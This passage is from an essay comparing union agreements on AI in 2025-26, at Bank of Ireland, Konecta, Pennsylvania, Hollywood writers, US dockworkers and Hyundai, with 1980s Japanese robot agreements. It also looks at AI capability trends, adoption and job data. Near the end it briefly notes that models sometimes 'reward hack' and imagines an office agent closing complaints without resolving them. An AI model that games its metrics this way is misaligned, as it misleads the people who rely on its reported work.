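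| Bank of Ireland, 2025 | Dialogue "encouraged" | Older job-security agreements reaffirmed | Yes, in working hours where needed for new technology | None |
| Konecta Italia, 2025 | Joint monitoring of the AI tool | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Pennsylvania state government, 2025 | Joint labour-management group | Stated aim, no guarantee reported | Training before staff can use AI | None reported |
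| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Meetings at least twice a year, if the union asks | None, but minimum staffing | None | None from AI |
| US East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2025 | Negotiated process for new equipment | None reported, but full automation banned | None reported | Container royalties |
| Hyundai Motor, 2026 | Company shares its plans | None reported, but 500 new jobs | None reported | Bonus and shares, not tied to robots |

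Nissan's 1983 text would have fallen short only in the last column.

### A bank, a call-centre company and a state government

The first three agreements all date from March 2025. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* presents them as models for other unions. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups.

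The headline figure is too high because it adds up the unions' whole memberships, including about 10,000 people across the financial sector in Ireland's Financial Services Union (FSU). The Irish agreement covers only staff in bands 1 to 3 at one bank.

Partnership on AI's *How banking sector workers in Ireland won AI protections* reports that Bank of Ireland agreed with the Financial Services Union (FSU) not to use AI in employment decisions and to put reskilling before layoffs. The text of the *AI Agreement between the Bank of Ireland Group and FSU* is weaker on both points. It gives employees the right not to face significant decisions based "solely and exclusively" on automated variables, so a manager may still use an AI system's assessment as long as a person makes the decision. It makes retraining one of the priorities for the bank and the union, and reaffirms the bank's existing job-security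 agreements without adding a new promise.

The agreement also requires all staff to be flexible about redeployment, and an employee who refuses a "reasonable alternative role" goes through the bank's existing change-management procedure. Like Nissan in 1983, the bank promised to look after displaced workers but kept control over where they would go. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

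By October 2026 the bank was expanding its use of AI, and almost 7,000 employees had completed courses in using services such as Microsoft Copilot, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland ‘accelerating’ AI’s role in fraud detection and financial guidance* (2026). The courses teach employees to use AI in their current jobs, but they don't show whether the bank will keep its most important promise, to find other work for people whose jobs disappear.

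FSU then submitted a draft to a second Irish bank, AIB, asking it to engage regularly with the union about its AI plans, train people to minimise job losses, keep humans in command and accept full collective bargaining over any material impact. Bargaining is a bigger commitment than the "dialogue" in the Bank of Ireland text.

**Konecta Italia** runs call centres for other companies. Its deal with the communication workers' union SLC-CGIL was the first company-level agreement on AI in Italy, according to Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers*. Italian law requires employers to negotiate over some new workplace technology, which gave the union leverage. The union won safeguards against surveillance but found it much harder to protect jobs.

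The agreement was experimental and lasted only 12 months, with joint monitoring of how the tool worked and whether the company kept to the terms. The three unions that signed, SLC-CGIL, FISTel-CISL and UILCOM-UIL (2025), called it a first answer to workers' concerns about the ethical management of AI.

In April 2025, six weeks after the AI agreement, SLC-CGIL, FISTel-CISL and UILCOM-UIL (2025) announced a collective redundancy procedure at Konecta, limited to workers who did not object, with payments for those who left. This was similar to the voluntary retirement that Japanese shipbuilders offered after the oil crisis. A bonus linked to profit is worth little to call-centre staff when their employer is losing business, and in May 2026 Konecta told the unions that it had missed the profit target for its 2025 performance bonus, according to the unions' notice *Konecta/Konecta R* (2026).

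In September 2026 Konecta declared a surplus of 670 full-time-equivalent posts, 600 in operations and 70 in support and staff functions, according to Senza Colonne News' *Call center, 670 esuberi annunciati da Konecta* (2026). The agreement's 12 months had run out by then, so it no longer applied unless the two sides had renewed it.

AI was only one of the causes. In an appeal to parliament that month, the unions also blamed falling orders from big clients, competitive bidding on price and the transfer of work abroad. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Call center* reports the unions' count of more than 2,500 declared redundancies at Konecta and two other companies. A promise limited to AI would have led to an argument about which cause was behind each redundancy.

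Most Italian call centres had no such agreement. In July 2026 the unions called two weeks of strikes and complained that employers often introduced chatbots and virtual assistants without prior consultation, retraining plans or job guarantees, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The unions accepted that innovation could not be stopped, much as Japanese federations had in the 1980s.

**Pennsylvania.** The union SEIU Local 668 represents about 10,000 of the state's employees. Its president, Steve Catanese, approached the state after it announced a trial of ChatGPT in 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, the two sides then signed a binding "side letter" to their contract that set up a joint labour-management group on generative AI. Governor Josh Shapiro published a separate letter of commitments to all state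 employees.

The side letter requires human workers to oversee and review what AI tools produce. It also confirms that a public employee is a person, which Catanese thought particularly important. Shapiro's letter says the state does not intend to replace its employees with AI, but this is one governor's statement of purpose and does not bind the state as a contract would.

By August 2026 more than 3,000 state employees were using AI, up from 175 in the trial, and another 6,000 were taking the training the state requires before they can use it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). The state says it has cut no jobs because of AI. So far it has used AI for fairly simple tasks, such as reading handwritten clemency applications and sorting customer requests, so the agreement has not had a hard test. Catanese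 doesn't regard the protections as "fully guaranteed forever".

Human review is also difficult. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked whether the reviewers have enough training to catch errors that are not obvious. People in the trial said that ChatGPT saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Published accounts of the agreement don't explain who decides how to use any time saved. The state could use it to serve the public better, give staff shorter hours, or leave posts empty when people retire.

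Another American employer, the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente, began talking to its unions before formal bargaining opened. In February 2025 it held a joint conference for about 80 managers and some 300 union leaders, according to *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Some of those present feared for their jobs, others already used AI at work, and many wanted to know how they could shape its role. Nissan's union had asked to be heard at a similarly early stage.

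### Writers and dockworkers

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike lets film and television companies use AI but prevents them from treating its output as a writer's work. A company cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit, cannot require a writer to use AI, and must disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI.

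The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television series. A company that used software to produce a first draft still had to hire those writers, which protected jobs without a no-dismissal guarantee. This suits an industry in which writers move from project to project rather than holding permanent jobs. The union did not win payment for the use of its members' scripts to train AI, but it reserved the right to challenge the practice. The contract ran until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over these terms again after less than three years.

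Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won stronger limits on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and approved a new contract in February 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment and sets terms for introducing semi-automated machines, including extra union jobs when employers add cranes.

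The dockworkers also have the clearest share of the gains from technology. Since about 1960, port employers have paid royalties on shipping containers, which needed far fewer people to load than loose cargo, and union members receive the money yearly. The new contract reserves the entire royalty fund for the union. Nissan's union had asked for a fair share without proposing a formula. A fixed payment per container or ton is much easier to enforce, because nobody has to work out how much the technology saved.

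Employers cannot move the port of New York to a state with weaker unions. Nissan could build trucks in Tennessee, and Konecta's clients could send their calls abroad, so workers at both companies had less bargaining power. The dockworkers' terms probably depend on their work being hard to move, and few of the office workers who now use AI have that advantage.

### Humanoid robots at Hyundai Motor

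The closest modern equivalent to the Nissan dispute is in South Korea. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's parent group announced plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, which it controls, at its plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028. Hyundai Motor's union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

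Hyundai's union demanded the same veto that Nissan's union had written into its draft. In June 2026, more than 86% of the Hyundai union's roughly 40,000 members voted to authorise a strike over pay, job security and robots (The Korea Times, 2026).

The two sides also considered paying production workers a fixed monthly salary. *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026) describes this as a response to AI, meant to protect workers' income. Nissan's workers, many of whom relied on overtime pay, had faced a similar problem. Experts warned Hyundai not to protect incomes at the expense of productivity. The published terms of the eventual deal do not include the fixed salary.

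The union held 15 strikes in July and August, totalling 60 hours and including its first full-day strike in ten years. The stoppages affected about 55,200 vehicles and cost 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to industry estimates cited by The Investor. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, gives a lower figure of more than 1 trillion won.

On 25 August Hyundai and its union agreed that robots and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, were essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. Hyundai promised to share developments in new technology openly, and both sides promised to manage the change together. Nissan and its union had opened their 1983 memorandum with almost the same statement. Both unions asked for a veto and settled for information, but Nissan's union also got a promise of no dismissals.

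Hyundai's union instead won 500 new production jobs, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, equal to about 1.3% of its membership. If 2.4% of members retire each year, about 1,900 will leave over two years, and the 500 recruits will replace only about a quarter of them. Hyundai could then shrink its workforce by attrition, as Nissan did, without breaking the agreement.

Hyundai agreed to raise its retirement age from 60 to 65 if the government changes national law. That would help older workers, but fewer people would retire each year, so attrition would absorb fewer of the jobs that robots replace.

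Workers did get a share of the company's profits. Under the deal, each worker gets a bonus of 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 Hyundai shares. The union had asked for 30% of the previous year's net profit. Everyone receives these payments for a good year, whatever caused it, and the payments will not automatically grow as robots save more money. *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement* (Lee, 2026) also reports that Hyundai dropped damages claims over union activities, which the union put at 21.37 billion won, and that a dispute over regular bonuses will return in the 2027 talks.

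Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast, equal to 48.4% of all members, according to Choi (2026) in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* ("Hyundai Motor and Union Conclude This Year's Wage Talks"). Members were clearly able to object, since 38% voted no, but many who voted yes may have done so for the pay rather than the clause on robots.

Hyundai will send its first Atlas robots to Georgia, where the Korean union has no members, and plans to use them more widely afterwards. By the time the robots reach South Korea, Hyundai will know how well they work and how many people they replace, but the union will know only what the company has chosen to share.

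### Consultation over AI in Japan

A study group at Japan's labour ministry reported in 2021 that about 30% of the firms it surveyed had adopted AI or similar technology within the previous five years. About half of those had consulted their workers about it, and about nine in ten of the firms that consulted reported benefits.

Out of every 100 firms surveyed, about 30 had adopted the technology, 15 had consulted, and 13 or 14 thought consulting had helped. Employers gave these answers, and managers who organised a consultation have a reason to think it went well. Workers may have seen it differently. Firms that consult may also already have had better relations with their staff.

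As with microelectronics in the 1980s, "consulted" can also mean only that an employer explained its plans.

Japan's union federations raised AI with employers in 2025. They included Denki Rengo, called Denki Roren in the 1980s, and the Japan Council of Metalworkers' Unions, which also covers car workers. UA Zensen, the largest industrial federation, also made demands. It organises workers in shops, restaurants and textile firms, and more than half its members are part-timers, whom the agreements of the 1980s left out. As in 1985, each company's union has to win these demands from its own employer.

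IndustriALL's *How unions are shaping the future of work* records similar demands from the global union federation's delegates, who want employers to involve workers before introducing AI and want agreements to include clauses that adapt as the technology changes. Such a clause would address the problem at Konecta, where the redundancies came after the one-year agreement ended.

Japan's government has left the terms of AI use at work to employers and unions, as it did with robots. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 promotes research and use, and sets up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies advice, but the law has no fines. It also does not oblige employers to consult workers before introducing AI, whereas Norway had a similar duty in 1977.

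Some large Japanese companies have cut jobs while making a profit. Panasonic Holdings announced 10,000 job cuts in May 2025, half of them in Japan, after a profitable year. In September 2025 Mitsubishi Electric offered early retirement to employees aged 53 and over while forecasting record profits. Neither company gave AI as the reason, so a guarantee modelled on Nissan's would not have applied.

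## How does AI at work differ from robots on an assembly line?

AI affects many occupations at once and is improving much faster than industrial robots did. This makes it harder to copy the Japanese practice of moving displaced workers to other jobs in the same company. But employers have adopted AI only a little faster than factories adopted robots, and so far they seem to be cutting jobs much as Nissan planned to, by hiring fewer people.

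### Speed

Robots replaced 1.8% of X Motor's staff in about ten years. AI is improving on a shorter timescale. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon on METR's tasks, most of them in software, doubles about every 3.6 months, or rises about tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

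But the 1.8% counts work that machines actually took over, while the time horizon is a test result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The horizon is based on the times of people who know no more about the project than a new hire would, and an experienced employee would get more done in eight hours. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check their results, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

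The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

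AI companies' own staff get less out of the models than the tests suggest. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how the company's researchers use AI agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents manage reliably in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's do. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

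The use of AI has spread much more slowly than its abilities have grown. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling about every 18 months. Robots per worker doubled about every 22 months on the trend Tani fitted to six countries. The measures differ, since a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee uses it, and the share of firms must be higher by now. Still, AI's spread among employers resembles the spread of robots more than the growth in its abilities does.

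AI use at work may speed up even if it has been slow so far. Nissan could not double its robots overnight, because each one needed a place on the line, tooling and people to program it. But an office that has already connected AI software to its records can give the software much more work as soon as a better model comes out.

### Breadth

A company can transfer a displaced worker only if it has other work that a machine cannot yet do. Welders replaced by robots could move to final assembly, machine maintenance or, temporarily, a car showroom. An insurer whose claims handlers, programmers, lawyers and call-centre staff all use the same AI models has fewer places to transfer people.

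Boutellier Organvidez's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) May Not Solve Japan's labor shortages* reviews research suggesting that robots mainly affected low-skilled jobs and ordinary software affected middle-skilled ones, while AI is likely to affect highly skilled jobs and older workers most. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2023 that about 80% of American workers could see AI affect at least a tenth of their tasks, and 19% at least half. A 2025 study by the International Labour Organization found that one in four workers worldwide has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that AI is more likely to change those jobs than to replace them (Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*).

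Boutellier Organvidez also points out that Japan's labour shortages are mostly in manual and physical jobs. Early robots took over welding jobs that employers struggled to fill, whereas AI mostly does office work, where Japan is less short of people. There are plenty of vacancies in other kinds of work, but they tend to be with other employers, such as hospitals, where an enterprise union cannot bargain for jobs.

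*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to move out of declining occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate. Eleven million is about 7% of American employees, roughly four times the share that robots replaced at X Motor in a similar period, although the estimate also covers other kinds of automation and wider economic change. The declining jobs are mainly in office support, retail and transport, while the growing ones are in healthcare, construction and management.

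Only about one in seven of these workers, or 1.6 million, could move with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A six-month company course, like Mitsubishi Electric's for displaced lift makers, would not qualify a worker for a job such as nursing.

Some work does remain inside the firm, because AI's abilities are uneven and people still have to check its output, handle unusual cases and decide what is worth doing. A bank could retrain clerks for this, as X Motor retrained welders to program robots. But checking work takes fewer people than doing it. At Zama, six people watched over robots that did the work of 100 welders. The remaining jobs may not last either. If the length of task a model can do kept growing at the rate METR reported, it would triple during a course as long as Mitsubishi Electric's. A worker could finish retraining and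 find that AI was already being used for the new job too.

### Cost

A robot from the Japan Robot Leasing Company cost a small firm 4.2 to 4.4 million yen a year before interest, nearly as much as a skilled worker. An AI subscription costs a tiny fraction of a salary. Assuming a subscription costs $30 a month and an employee costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself if it saves the employee about three minutes of an eight-hour day.

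Small firms that are slow to use AI are therefore not usually short of credit, so cheap loans or a leasing company would do little for them. The larger obstacle is the time it takes to make the software useful. Installing a robot could cost more than the machine. The equivalent work with AI is putting records in order, writing instructions, checking results and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. METR's remark about new hires applies here too, because a model has only the information someone has written down or given it, and in a small workshop much of what it needs is in the owner's head.

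AI can still be expensive for heavy users. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. An employer that wants agents to do whole projects, rather than help an employee write emails, may face costs closer to those of a robot. But the employer can stop paying at short notice, which a small firm with a five-year robot lease could not.

### Demand

The scale effect saved car workers' jobs because sales rose as cars became cheaper and better. Whether it will save office jobs depends on how much demand for a service grows when it becomes cheaper.

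For each 1% cut in price, an office may need a smaller rise in sales than a factory to win back the jobs lost to automation. In the earlier factory example, where labour was half of costs, sales had to rise by 5% for every 1% off the price to bring all the jobs back. Suppose an office spends 80% of its costs on staff, and AI does the work of 20 people out of 100 for a tenth of what they cost. Costs then fall by 14.4%. The office still needs 25% more business to employ 100 people again, but if its prices fall as much as its costs, it needs only about 1.7% more sales for every 1% off the price.

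This works only if the office passes the saving on to customers and they want more of what it sells. Demand for software is likely to grow, since many firms would order programs they cannot afford today. The same is true of legal advice and private tuition, which many people go without because of the price. Demand for payroll and bookkeeping is unlikely to grow much, because a company needs only one set of accounts however cheap they become.

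So far, growth has not been enough to protect American office jobs. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together produce over 40% of US GDP. These industries have kept growing but have lost jobs since late 2022. AI is only one explanation, alongside more efficient operations and companies correcting excess pandemic hiring.

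The evidence on call centres is mixed. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The last eight quarterly readings were each lower than a year earlier, the only such declines in 70 readings since 2009. Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry, much of which is call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI was "fueling its expansion".

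Call-centre jobs can grow in the Philippines even while AI removes such work, if work is moving there faster than AI is removing it. The unions at Konecta blamed foreign relocation as well as AI for the Italian job losses. Studies of robots face the same problem, because one firm's new jobs may come from a rival. Judging by the worldwide figures, cheaper calls have not led companies to buy enough extra ones to keep employment at its peak.

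### Ownership

In the boom years, Japanese companies made the robots and Japanese companies bought them, so the savings and the robot makers' profits mostly stayed in the country, where workers could try to get a share through wages and bonuses.

The strongest AI models come from a few American companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research organisation Epoch AI. The two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of abilities came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. A Japanese insurer that rents such a model pays an American supplier, and no Japanese union bargains with that supplier.

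But most of the gain probably goes to the employer. On the assumptions above, an employee who saves a fifth of the working day frees time worth $12,000 a year, and the subscription costs 3% of that. The employer could share the rest with staff whether the supplier is in Osaka or San Francisco. Suppliers could raise prices later, especially if few competitors were left, and a larger share would then go abroad.

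Governments have unequal access to AI suppliers' profits. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The United States could raise much of that money from AI companies, while Japan would have to raise most of it from the companies that use AI.

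### Could an employer promise no dismissals?

To avoid dismissals, an office that uses AI must meet the same condition as a car maker that uses robots. Its output must grow each year by at least (1 + *p*)(1 − *a*) − 1, where *p* is the growth in productivity and *a* is the share of staff who leave.

Suppose AI comes to do half the work in a customer service office with 1,000 employees, doubling productivity. Nissan expected to lose 5% to 6% of its workers a year. American employers lose far more, with about 2% of employees quitting each month in 2025, or 24 a year for every 100 jobs, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job turnover. The middle column uses half that rate, for an office where staff stay longer.

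| How long AI takes to do half the work | If 5% leave a year | If 12% leave | If 24% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | +1.8% | −5.7% | −18.5% |
| Three years | +19.7% | +10.9% | −4.2% |
| One year | +90% | +76% | +52% |

The figures are the annual output growth needed to avoid a surplus of workers. If AI took over half the work over ten years, an ordinary American office of 1,000 people could keep its promise not to dismiss anyone even if its business shrank quickly. Over three years, it could do so with no growth, because it would need 500 people and only about 440 of the original staff would be left. With Nissan's turnover, about 860 would be left, some 360 too many. If AI took over half the work in a single year, no plausible growth would prevent dismissals at any of these turnover rates.

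High turnover therefore gives most employers more room than Nissan had, if they spread the change over several years. It also makes the guarantee worth less to workers, since many of those it covers would have left soon anyway.

The last column is too optimistic, because new recruits are the most likely to quit, so an office that stops hiring will lose fewer people each year. Quits also fall when hiring slows. In the United States, they fell from about 3% of employees a month at the height of the 2022 hiring boom to 2% in 2025. If many kinds of office froze hiring together, people would have no other jobs to move to and very few would leave. Car makers in the 1980s faced a milder version of this problem, because robots were not also reducing the work in shops and offices.

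### What is happening to jobs

The clearest sign of adjustment in the United States is a lack of new jobs. Irwin and Brown summarise a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar jobs now number 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

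The actual fall in white-collar jobs is about 0.6% a year. At the average American quit rate, employers could achieve this without dismissals by leaving only one vacancy in 40 unfilled.

The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that growth would have continued on its earlier trend. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. The timing supports these explanations for the early years, since white-collar industries began losing jobs in late 2022, when hardly any firms used generative AI.

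The evidence on young people points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. Entry-level hiring for technology jobs in New York City has also "plummeted", according to Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026). Nissan's school-leavers faced something similar in 1983. The difference with AI is that beginners' routine tasks are also how people learn to do senior work, including checking AI.

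*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had not changed pay or hours for Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time. The study is careful, but its data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks alone, so it is better evidence about chatbots than about AI today.

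People without a permanent job have fared worse. Boutellier Organvidez cites a study of a large online marketplace, where freelancers got less work and earned less after ChatGPT came out. Those who offered high-quality services seem to have lost more. Clients could cut back on freelancers without dismissing anyone themselves, just as Japanese car makers could when they stopped using a supplier.

### What the robot agreements hardly covered

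A welding robot recorded little about the people beside it, so Nissan's agreement did not need to cover surveillance. An AI assistant can record every question an employee asks it, every draft and every customer call, and a manager can use it to rank staff by speed or tone. Sohyo's 1985 demand for limits on using computer data to judge individuals fits AI better than most of the terms Nissan signed, and the Konecta agreement shows that a union can win such safeguards.

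Such records can also be used to train AI. A playback robot copied a welder's movements too, but the welder who taught it usually kept his job at the same company. Recordings of a call-centre worker's best conversations could train a system that the employer, or its supplier, sells to other call centres.

On an assembly line, safety meant keeping people out of reach of the robot's arm. An AI agent with access to a company's email, payments and records can do damage with nobody nearby, and can repeat a mistake with thousands of customers before an employee notices. Models also sometimes earn a good score without doing the task as intended, which is why METR's reviewers check test runs for "reward hacks" before publishing a result. In an office, an agent measured by the number of complaints it closes could close them without resolving them, and the employee who signed off the work might get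 the blame. Car workers could see a dangerous machine and stop the line, as Nissan's union did for a week in 1981. To do the same with an AI agent, office workers would need access to its records and authority to switch it off.

Consultation is harder too, because AI has no delivery date. Nissan's union could object when the company planned a robot, installed it, tested it and started it up. An AI subscription may go through none of those stages, and the supplier can replace the model without any decision by the employer. New models come out often, and METR added results for more than 15 to its chart between June 2025 and May 2026. A clause that requires talks "before new technology arrives" would cover the first contract with an AI company, but perhaps not a later model that can do most of a department's work.
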